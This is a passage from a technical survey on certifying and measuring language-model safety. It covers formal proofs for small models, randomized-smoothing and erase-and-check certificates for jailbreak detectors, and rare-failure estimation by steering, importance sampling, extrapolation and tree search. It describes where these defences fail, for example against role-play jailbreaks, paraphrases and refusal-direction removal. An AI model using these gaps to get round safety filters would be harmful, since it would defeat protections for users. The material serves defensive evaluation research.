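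The explanation also leaves small errors that Gross and colleagues could not account for. In one proof, they approximated each of four matrices by its main pattern. The actual error in the product of the four was small, but a proof has to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst way. This made the bound orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, which would be a serious obstacle for deep networks. They suggest replacing the worst case with a best guess about typical errors, though this would give up the guarantee.

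Later work has extended the method only to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks that learn operations from abstract algebra, and found that a better explanation gave shorter and tighter proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores building proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's internal activity using a few features at a time.

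### How large a model anyone has certified

Zhang and colleagues certified individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had found two heads in its first layer that both seemed to spot repeated words. Zhang and colleagues allowed every number in the token vectors to shift by up to 0.0005 and checked whether each head would still attend most to the same token. They certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only 1.7%. These are full proofs, but they cover one layer and not the model's answer.

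The method certified GPT-2's most likely next token in 90% of 50 test cases against only the 20 leading candidates, and in 40% against the whole vocabulary. Both figures depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and doubled for safety. Sampling can miss the worst point, so these results are not full proofs, although an attack program found no counterexamples. A proven error term was available, but on a synthetic four-layer model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

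The largest pretrained language model with a complete white-box proof about its output seems to be a variant of BERT-tiny, which has two layers and about four million parameters. Zhang and colleagues replaced one of its functions with a similar one that α-CROWN could handle, and α-CROWN then certified 80% of the model's judgements about whether a film review was positive. Image classifiers can be larger. The competition included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The winning tool must have answered some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 to reach its score, though some of those answers may have been counterexamples rather than proofs.

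Even the BERT-tiny proof covers only shifts of up to 0.002 in the token vectors. Zhang and colleagues calculate that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proof does not cover replacing a single token, and an attacker who can type only real words cannot make a change that small. For large chatbots, certificates measured in changed tokens usually apply to a randomized version of the system or to a filter around it.

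## Certifying a randomized version of the system

A verifier that can only query a model cannot rule out a bad string it has not tried. Randomized smoothing instead certifies a new system that makes many noisy copies of each input, runs the original model on all of them and averages the results. One bad string barely affects an average over thousands of copies, and a small change to the input leaves the collection of copies almost the same. The average therefore can't change quickly, however erratic the original model is. The method needs no access to weights, so it works on models that are secret or too large for a verifier to analyze.

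Researchers developed the method for images, where the noise is usually Gaussian, meaning that the software adds a random number from a bell curve to every pixel. Suppose the original model, called the base model, gives the right label on a share p of the noisy copies. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority label stays the same for any change to the image shorter than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

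where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

For the two-number filter in the first section, this formula gives the exact margin. The example request was 4 units from the filter's boundary. With σ = 2, that is two standard deviations, so the filter refuses about 97.7% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, which gives a radius of 2 × 2 = 4. The radius is exact because, among all base models that refuse 97.7% of the copies, one with a flat boundary loses refusals fastest as the input moves towards the boundary. For other models, the smoothed system's true margin may be larger than the certified radius.

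### Noise for text

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is ill-defined for tokens, because you can't add a number like 0.1 to a word. One alternative is to hide tokens at random.

Suppose a safety detector, a model that labels requests as safe or unsafe, reads copies of a request in which software has masked each token with probability 0.9. The detector's score is the share of copies that it flags as unsafe. Now someone replaces d tokens. If the software happens to mask all d of those positions, the detector sees exactly what it would have seen before the change. The replacement can matter only when at least one of the d tokens stays visible, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᵈ. The score therefore can't fall by more than that:

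$$g(x') \ge g(x) - (1 - 0.9^d)$$

If the original score is 0.95, replacing five tokens can lower it by at most 0.41, to 0.54. Replacing six could lower it by as much as 0.47, to 0.48. If the system blocks every request that scores above 0.5, the certified radius is five tokens.

A score of 0.95 is hard to reach with 90% masking, because the detector receives an average of only two tokens from a 20-token request. Masking only 10% of the tokens leaves the request readable, but a single replacement then stays visible 90% of the time, and the guaranteed score falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

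### Finding the worst case as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues find the lowest score that any detector could give the altered request, given its score on the original. They treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. Each possible noisy copy is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original request, and its value is its probability under the altered one. The worst-case detector flags copies whose total weight equals the known score, with the lowest possible total value. It does this by taking the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight first.

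For masking, the knapsack argument gives the same bound as the argument above. Copies that show at least one of the d original tokens cannot come from the altered request, so their ratio is 0. All other copies have a ratio of 1. The argument also proves that nobody can improve the masking bound knowing only the detector's score.

The method is more useful when the noise swaps tokens for random ones. For example, a request might be a single token, A, from a vocabulary of three. The noise keeps the token 60% of the time and swaps it for each of the other two 20% of the time. The detector flags 90% of the noisy copies of A, and an attacker changes the request to B.

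| Noisy copy | Probability if the request is A | Probability if the request is B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The worst-case detector flags every copy that reads A or C and half of those that read B. Copies that read A or C make up 80% of the copies of the original request. Under the altered request, the detector flags 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 of the copies, so the score can't fall below 0.7. Masking 40% of the time would guarantee only 0.3. Random swaps give a higher guarantee because a copy that reads A could have come from either request.

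This advantage almost disappears with a real vocabulary, because a random swap rarely produces the one token that would cause confusion. Chen and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge as the vocabulary grows. With the 50,257 tokens in their experiments, equal scores nearly always give equal certified radii.

### How far the token certificates reach

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 harmful requests. Each detector was a chatbot instructed to label requests. They made noisy copies of each request by changing each token with probability 0.1. Because models handle damaged text poorly, a second model tried to restore each copy before the detector labelled it. With random swaps as the noise, the average certified radius was 1.02 tokens for a detector based on Vicuna-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 2.02 for GPT-4o.

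These radii depend on a very low threshold. The system treats a request as harmful if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. Chen and colleagues also calculated the average radius at higher thresholds, using masking with three of their detectors:

| Share of copies that must look harmful | Average certified radius (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 1.64 |
| 0.01% | 1.39 |
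| 0.1% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 0 |

The masking formula explains the pattern. Even if a detector flags every copy of the original request, the guaranteed score is only 10% after one replacement, 1% after two and 0.1% after three. At the lowest threshold, no request can have a certified radius above four.

A certified radius of two tokens therefore guarantees only that the detector would still flag at least 0.0046% of the noisy copies after any two replacements. A system that checked one copy per request might miss the altered request almost every time. If exactly 0.0046% of copies would be flagged, the system would need to check about 65,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one flagged.

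A threshold this low could also block harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose it by testing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the prompt's true score is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence. They note that they used the same prompts to choose the threshold, so the test does not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

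The average radius rises to 6.41 tokens for the Llama-3-8B detector in a more restricted setting, where the first ten tokens of the request are fixed and free of noise. The software adds 20 copies of a padding string to the end, then changes each token after the first ten with probability 0.25. The certificate covers replacements among those later tokens, but not an arbitrary string added to the end.

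More noise gives a larger radius in this setting. The radius reaches 11.47 tokens when the noise changes half of the region. It becomes infinite when the noise changes the whole region, because the detector then judges the request by its first ten tokens alone. Chen and colleagues warn that such a radius is misleading, since a few words at the end can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

### Erasing instead of averaging

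The erase-and-check method protects against added text without using noise. To cover endings of up to 20 tokens, a safety filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. The system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If someone adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the system blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original.

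Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report in *Breaking the Assumptions* that the method's inventors certified 92% of harmful requests with one filter and 99% with another. Unlike the scores in randomized smoothing, these rates do not fall as the permitted ending gets longer. But checking more versions creates more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the 21 versions were independent, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are probably not independent, so the real rate should be lower.

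The number of versions to check also grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. For a 40-token prompt, covering up to three added tokens takes about 10,700 checks, and covering up to five takes about 760,000.

Erase-and-check works only if removing the attacker's text leaves a request the filter recognises. Pratap and colleagues tested it on six open models with 100 public jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language, such as role-play. The attacks succeeded at exactly the same rate no matter how many tokens the method erased. The theorem is still correct, but it does not cover these prompts because they have no separate ending to remove.

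### Insertions, deletions and images

A masking certificate covers only word replacements. Inserting one word shifts every later word by one position, so it may count as changing most of the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) also covers insertions and deletions by using noise that deletes words. Two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their words, so random deletion can reduce both to the same text.

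Suppose the noise deletes each word with probability 0.9, and a classifier with two labels labels 95% of the noisy copies correctly. For d replacements, the bound is the same as for masking, so the certificate covers up to five replacements. An inserted word has no effect if the noise deletes it, so after d insertions the fraction labelled correctly is at least 0.95 × 0.9ᵈ, which stays above 0.5 for up to six insertions. If someone deletes d words, the altered text's noisy copies are the same as those copies of the original in which the noise deleted all d words. In the worst case, every error is among those copies, and the error rate rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.9ᵈ, which stays below 0.5 for up to 21 deletions. A certificate for all three kinds of edit together has to use the worst combination of them.

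Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of words from longer texts, because longer texts can usually lose more and stay readable. They tested this on a small classifier that rates Yelp reviews from one to five stars, computing each certificate from 4,000 noisy copies of the review. The average certified radius was 0.99 words, compared with 0.75 for a fixed deletion rate. Accuracy was 57%, compared with 69% for the same kind of classifier without noise.

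The paper also reports that its certificates cover up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts than earlier ones. For a review of a few hundred words, each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly ten million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude allows for only four or five more edits.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses synonyms as noise to certify GPT-3.5's answers. The average certified radius ranges from 1.16 words on maths problems to 3.51 on news articles. The method generates 1,000 noisy copies in about a seventh of the time an earlier method needed, because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. But a language model first shortens each text to its most important words, and the certificate covers changes only to the shortened text. An edit to the full text could also change which words the model keeps. The bound includes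 a factor for how stable the synonym step is, and a lower value gives a larger radius, so the guarantee depends on the evidence for that value.

An attacker may be able to change a picture and its caption together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, show that separate certificates for the text and the image don't guarantee the joint decision, because an attacker could stay within both limits and still change it. They therefore solve a single worst-case problem for both, adding Gaussian noise to the image and making random swaps in the text.

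They tested it on a safety filter for memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone but harmful together. The average certificate covered 3.07 tokens added at the end. With one added token, it also covered an image change of length 3.76, close to the 3.99 for images alone. They averaged over 100 memes, out of 400, that at least one method could certify, so the average for all the memes would be lower. For edits anywhere in the text, the average was 0.33 tokens, so at least two thirds of the memes had no certificate for even one token. These results use the same 0.0046% threshold. Certifying one meme took about 500 seconds on an H100, a high-end AI chip. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii.

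### What the guarantee covers

Most of these certificates cover a detector or classifier, not the model that writes the answer. In principle, the same method could certify the answer if a judge checked the output for each noisy copy, but it would guarantee only a minimum probability of a safe answer. With 25% masking, that guaranteed minimum cannot exceed 6.25% after two replacements, which is too low to be useful for a chatbot. Chen and colleagues describe certifying a detector as a workaround. This is reasonable if the detector screens every request, because a blocked request never reaches the chatbot. It does not protect against harmful requests that the detector would miss even without an attack.

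A certificate for the smoothed system also gives no bound on the margin of the base model. A developer could solve this by deploying the smoothed system, but it is less accurate and needs much more computation. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that smoothing typically takes tens of thousands of model runs per input. Their method cuts the computation needed to certify an image by nearly a factor of ten, but they did not test it on text. Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each request for their certificates, though 100,000 gave the same average radius. Their certificates took about two weeks in total on eight high-end chips, which was feasible for a one-off test. Running even 100,000 copies of every request in a deployed chatbot would take far more computation.

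The small number of tokens is easier to justify. Chen and colleagues estimated the fewest tokens someone would have to change in each request to remove its harmful meaning. On average, a request would stay harmful after any 2.12 changes, so the GPT-4o detector's certified radius of 2.02 is close to the most that a certificate should cover. A larger radius could make the detector flag harmless requests. This justification holds only for short requests. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.84, even with the better of two noise levels.

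The certificate also doesn't help with paraphrases. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Noise can make a model more vulnerable to changes the certificate doesn't cover. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attack put example conversations before the request. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of the time without a defence, but only 16% when the system randomly swapped tokens and 30% when it masked them.

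Finally, testers estimate the score from a sample of noisy copies, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Chen and colleagues use 99% confidence for each request separately, so across 50 requests the chance that at least one certificate is too large could be as high as 40%. This is the easiest objection to answer, because requiring more confidence barely lowers the score a tester can certify. If a detector flags all of a million copies, the tester can be 99% confident that its true score is above 99.9995%. Requiring 99% confidence in all 50 certificates at once lowers that bound only to 99.9991%.

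## Estimating the chance of a bad answer to one prompt

A certificate for a smoothed system depends on counting how many noisy copies of a request a detector flags. Counting also works for an ordinary chatbot, which needs no added noise because its answers to a single prompt already vary. To estimate a prompt's failure probability, a tester draws n answers, has the judge check each one and divides the number of violations by n.

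The Clopper-Pearson interval shows how far the true probability could be from that fraction. Its upper limit is the highest failure probability that would produce so few violations at least 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the lowest that would produce so many at least 2.5% of the time. The interval uses exact binomial probabilities, so it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, however rare failures are. For 10 violations in 10,000 answers, it runs from 0.00048 to 0.00184, so the upper limit is nearly four times the lower one.

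If there are no violations, only the upper limit matters, and the tester can allow it the full 5%. The limit is then the failure probability at which n clean answers in a row have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 clean answers, the upper limit on the chance of a bad answer is about 0.0003. If people send the prompt a million times a day, the model could still fail up to about 300 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean answers.

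Measuring a small probability accurately takes even more answers, because a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations. For a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this would take about 100 billion answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,048,576 direct samples to estimate the chance of a toxic story and got 1.24 in 100,000. Only 13 of those samples were toxic, so the estimate is still quite uncertain, with a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000.

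### What a single answer hides

Most safety tests draw far fewer answers than this. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed on many more requests when they drew 10,000 answers to each instead of one. The other four models they tested on the same 313 requests, from a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, also failed on many more requests after repeated sampling.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
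|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

The last column depends heavily on the judge. Angell and colleagues used a small model trained to score answers from 0 to 1, and counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. If such a judge wrongly flagged only one refusal in 10,000, it would still flag at least one on 63% of the requests. Some of the increase could therefore be judge error, although the same judge scored all five models and found far fewer failures in Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. A judge accurate enough for testing one answer per prompt may be much too inaccurate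 for measuring rare failures.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling avoids most of the waste in drawing thousands of refusals. The tester draws answers from a proposal, a different model that fails more often, and corrects for the difference. For a fixed prompt, let M(y) be the probability that the target model gives the answer y, let Q(y) be the same probability for the proposal, and let J(y) be 1 if the judge finds a violation and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total probability of all violating answers. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

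$$p = \sum_y M(y)\,J(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{M(y)}{Q(y)}\,J(y)$$

The expression on the right is an average over answers from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it from n such answers:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,J(y_i)$$

The ratio M(y)/Q(y) is the answer's weight. The tester computes it by running both models over the finished text and multiplying together the ratios of their probabilities for each token. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every violating answer that the target can.

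Suppose the target violates the property in one of every 1,000 answers, the proposal violates it in half of its answers, and each violating answer is 500 times as likely under the proposal as under the target. Each violation then has a weight of 1/500. Out of 500 answers from the proposal, about 250 violate the property, so the estimate is 250 × (1/500) ÷ 500 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of about 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 answers to reach the same precision.

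Real proposals don't raise the probability of every failure by the same factor. Yang and colleagues separate the resulting error into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here r is the proposal's failure rate, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different violating answers. In the example, r is 0.5 and χ² is 0, so the bracket equals 1. If χ² were 99, the bracket would equal 199, compared with 999 for plain sampling, and the thousandfold saving would shrink to a factor of five. Long answers make this worse because small differences between token probabilities multiply. If the proposal makes each token in a 100-token answer 5% less likely than the target does, the answer's weight is about 169.

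### Building the proposal

Angell and colleagues create their proposal distribution with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. For harmful requests, they partly remove the direction associated with refusing. Stronger steering makes harmful answers more frequent, but it also makes the proposal less like the target and the importance weights more uneven.

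They use two adjustments to keep the proposal close to the target. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. If the target contributes a tenth of the mixture, each token has at least a tenth of its probability under the target, so it can multiply the weight by at most ten. This is only a partial safeguard, because the weight could still reach 10²⁰ over 20 tokens. The second adjustment has the steered model write the opening tokens and the target write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both models and don't affect the weight.

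This leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. An ideal proposal would give only violating answers, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal p, so a single sample would give the exact result. Building this proposal would require already knowing p, so Angell and colleagues look for the settings that come closest to it. They draw answers using randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones and weight them. They then pick the settings under which those answers have the highest weighted average log probability. This approach, called the cross-entropy method, can compare many settings without drawing new answers for each. They use 10% of the requests to choose the settings and apply the same proposal to all the requests.

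With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, and it could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts, two kinds of misbehaviour that harmless questions can provoke. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

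The comparison left out requests on which plain sampling had found no harmful answers, so it gives little evidence of the method's accuracy for probabilities well below one in 10,000, where testers need it most. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface.

### How much the wording matters

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test many versions of each request. They had another chatbot, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the model. The estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimate rose from 1.3 in ten million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. For another, Phi-4's rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

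Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the increase, but fresh plain samples confirmed that the worst rewordings were more dangerous. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%.

The very low estimates have much less support. At a rate of 1.3 in ten million, ordinary sampling would produce an average of one violation in nearly eight million answers. If the estimates for the original wordings are too low, the true increases from rewording are smaller than they appear. Either way, an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk from the same request in other words. Predicting failures on unseen prompts takes a separate forecast based on many such estimates.

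### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is far too low. Suppose that, on one prompt, the target model agrees immediately in one answer out of 10,000 and starts to refuse but then drifts into helping in nine out of 10,000, so the true failure probability is 0.001. A tester samples from a proposal distribution steered towards immediate agreement, where half the answers agree immediately but only one in a million drifts. Unless the sample is very large, it will probably contain no drifting answers, and the estimate will be about 0.0001, a tenth of the true value.

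In about 999 out of 1,000 runs of 1,000 samples from this proposal, the tester sees about 500 immediate agreements, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimates the failure probability at 0.0001. This estimate is ten times too low, even though its apparent standard error is about 3%. In the remaining run, the tester sees one drifting answer with a weight of 900, and the estimate jumps to about 0.9. These rare overestimates make the average over all runs exactly right.

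The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem. Testers often compute the effective sample size, which falls when a few samples have much larger weights than the rest. In this example, all the observed violations have the same weight, so the effective sample size among them equals their number, the highest value it can take. Yang and colleagues warn that a high effective sample size does not guarantee that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

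Iterative Unalignment fine-tunes a copy of the target model to fail more often and penalises it for moving too far from the original. When the penalty was too small, the copy concentrated on a few kinds of failure, and the estimated probabilities of failure were far too low. The method adjusts the penalty during training to prevent this, but it still needs a smooth score that rises as an answer gets closer to failure. If the score ignores one kind of failure, adjusting the penalty can't correct for the omission.

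Yang and colleagues tested their method mainly on events whose probabilities they could measure independently, such as a given word appearing in a short text. The model gives the word a probability at every position, so even texts without the word help show how likely it is. This gave them reliable reference values down to one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, they estimated the chance of rare words appearing in 50-token texts. For probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Plain sampling needed about 92 million samples for the same accuracy. Their method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling, even including the computation for training the proposal.

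The method helped less with more complicated events. When a ten-token text had to contain three given words in any order, the method used 11 times less computation than plain sampling for the rarest event tested. For the most common event it used about 146 times more, because training the proposal took far more computation than sampling until the event occurred. None of these events was a harmful answer, and the largest model had 2.6 billion parameters.

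Their tests also exposed a problem with mean squared relative error, a common way to score estimators. An estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81, but an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 1. The estimates for one rare word were the worst in a set, yet they improved most over plain sampling on this measure because most of them were far too low. For safety, an underestimate is usually the worse mistake, so Yang and colleagues measure errors in factors of ten and count an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) avoids estimation error by adding up the probabilities of harmful answers already found, which gives a guaranteed lower bound.

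### Extending a line from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also start from a less safe version of the model, but they don't reweight its answers. Their method, logit path extrapolation, measures how often a series of blended models fails and extends the trend to the safe model. At each token, the software runs both models on the text so far and blends their logits:

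$$\ell_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{safe}}$$

The method then draws the next token from the blended logits. The answers come from the less safe model at α = 0 and from the safe one at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises.

Suppose a blend at α = 0.6 fails on 10% of its answers and a blend at 0.7 fails on 1%. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so extending this trend gives 0.1% at 0.8, 0.01% at 0.9 and 0.001% at 1.0, which is the safe model. The tester can estimate that the safe model fails on one in 100,000 answers without seeing it fail.

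Such a long extension magnifies small errors. If the tester drew 100 answers at each blend, the 1% at α = 0.7 is a single failure. One more failure would make it 2% and raise the estimate at α = 1.0 by a factor of 16, to 0.016%. Using more blends reduces this error. Pernice and Aranguri scan α down from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each blend, until at least half of them fail. They then work back up with 13 to 100 answers per blend and stop at the first blend with no failures. That stopping rule could push estimates up, because a blend that rarely fails enters the fit only when the sample happens to include a failure.

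Logit path extrapolation was tested on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and on a version of it with the refusal direction removed. The test requests came from HarmBench, another public benchmark, and the model had refused each of them 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which requests would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 samples. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples.

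This result shows how well the estimates rank requests, not how accurate the estimated rates are. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group with failures would get a higher estimate than one from the group without. It would be the same if every estimate were ten times too low. The group without failures may also include requests that can fail, since a request with a failure probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 100,000 samples.

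The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the version tested drew answers straight from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and choice of settings that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights. The test therefore doesn't show which of the two full methods is better.

Pernice and Aranguri have no theory for why the line is straight and say it may not be in other settings. The line would be nearly straight if a model made only one choice between two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. Blending the logits changes the log odds of that choice by the same amount at every step, and for small probabilities the log odds almost equal the log probability. But a real answer involves hundreds of choices and can go wrong in several ways.

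A second kind of failure could bend the line. Suppose the rate of the first kind falls from 10% at α = 0.6 to 0.001% at α = 1.0, as in the example, while the rate of the second stays at 0.01% for every blend. At 0.6 and 0.7 the total rates are 10.01% and 1.01%, so the tester would hardly notice the second kind. At 1.0 the true rate is 0.011%, about 11 times what the line predicts. Like importance sampling, the method can badly underestimate the risk when the less safe model mostly fails in a different way from the safe one.

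### Rare events in physics

Physicists and chemists have long had to estimate the chance of events that their simulations almost never produce, such as a molecule changing shape. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapted their methods to text. They need no less safe model. Instead, they use a score φ(y) for each answer and sample from a version of the target that favours extreme scores:

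$$M_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda\,\phi(y)}\,M(y)$$

A negative λ favours high scores, and a more negative λ favours them more strongly. The software starts with one text, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule based on λ and the scores of the old and new versions. After many repetitions, the accepted texts follow the tilted distribution. The researchers do this for several values of λ, then combine the results with a statistical method from chemistry to recover probabilities under the original model.

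One test of tilted sampling used a model with 8 million parameters, trained to write children's stories, and estimated how often it produced text that was very hard to read. The method was compared with directly sampling 4.2 million stories, which involved generating a similar amount of text. Direct sampling found few or no extreme examples, while tilted sampling estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. Many of the extreme stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave them fairly high probabilities. Tilted sampling can therefore produce examples of rare failures as well as estimate how often they happen.

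Doubling the number of steps changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably accurate only to the order of magnitude. They had no independent reference to check them against.

Unlike steering, the basic method needs only the model's completions, not its weights. But it works best with a graded measure of harm, because a yes-or-no score can't guide the process towards a failure before one appears. Engineers use a related method that splits a small probability into a product of larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it by varying the prompts instead of the answers.

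Small edits to one text may also never lead to a very different kind of failure. When Yang and colleagues ran the physics method on their rare-word events, it estimated moderately rare ones accurately but found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They gave it 1.38 times as much computation as their own method used, including training. That was enough for a fair comparison, but the test doesn't show how the physics method would perform in a much longer run.

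## Proving bounds by exploring the model's possible answers

A tester who has the model's weights can compute the exact probability of any answer, which is information that simple counting doesn't use. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The model gives the probability of each token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along its path.

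Only one answer can come out of each draw, so the probabilities of different answers add up. If a tester has found a set V of violating answers and a set S of safe ones, the failure probability p must satisfy

$$\sum_{y \in V} M(y) \;\le\; p \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{y \in S} M(y)$$

The gap between the two bounds is the total probability of the answers the tester hasn't resolved. These bounds always contain the true value if the judge is right, whereas a Clopper-Pearson interval has a small chance of missing it.

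In this small example tree, each branch stands for a whole phrase. A model starts by apologising (80%), agreeing to help (12%) or asking a question (8%). After any phrase, it ends the answer 75% of the time and continues 25% of the time. The judge classes an answer as a violation if the model agrees and then stops, and classes the other finished answers as safe. The tester always follows the most probable unfinished branch.

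| Branch followed | Violating | Safe | Unresolved | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Apologises | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% to 40% |
| Apologises and carries on | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% to 25% |
| Agrees | 9% | 75% | 16% | 9% to 25% |
| Asks a question | 9% | 81% | 10% | 9% to 19% |

Each safe answer lowers the upper bound and each violating answer raises the lower bound, so the interval never widens. A real tree is far too large to explore fully, so each method has to choose which branches to follow.

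### Steering the search towards harmful answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes only the lower bound, so its search prioritises branches that look harmful. It averages the model's internal activations over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with harm. It then scores each unfinished branch by its probability and by how closely its activations match that direction, and extends the highest-scoring one. If the judge classifies an unfinished answer as harmful, the search adds that answer's probability to the bound and turns to other branches. This assumes that the answer stays harmful whatever the model writes next.

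The direction only affects which answers the search explores. The sum uses the model's own probabilities, so a poor direction lowers the bound but never makes it false. An importance-sampling estimate lacks this guarantee and can be far above the true value.

Each test allowed about 1,000 generated tokens. For three prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, the best lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer ranged from 4 in 100 million to 1.3 in a million. For one prompt to Phi-4, the best was 3 in 100 trillion. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so it gave lower bounds of zero and upper bounds of 4% to 28%.

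A developer whose model answers a million queries a day would want to know about a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. At the same volume, the Phi-4 bound guarantees only one failure in about 90,000 years. The true rate could be much higher, but the bound is no evidence that it is. In three of the four tests, the judge only looked for a few listed words, so it would have counted a useless answer that mentioned one of them.

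### Following the most probable branch first

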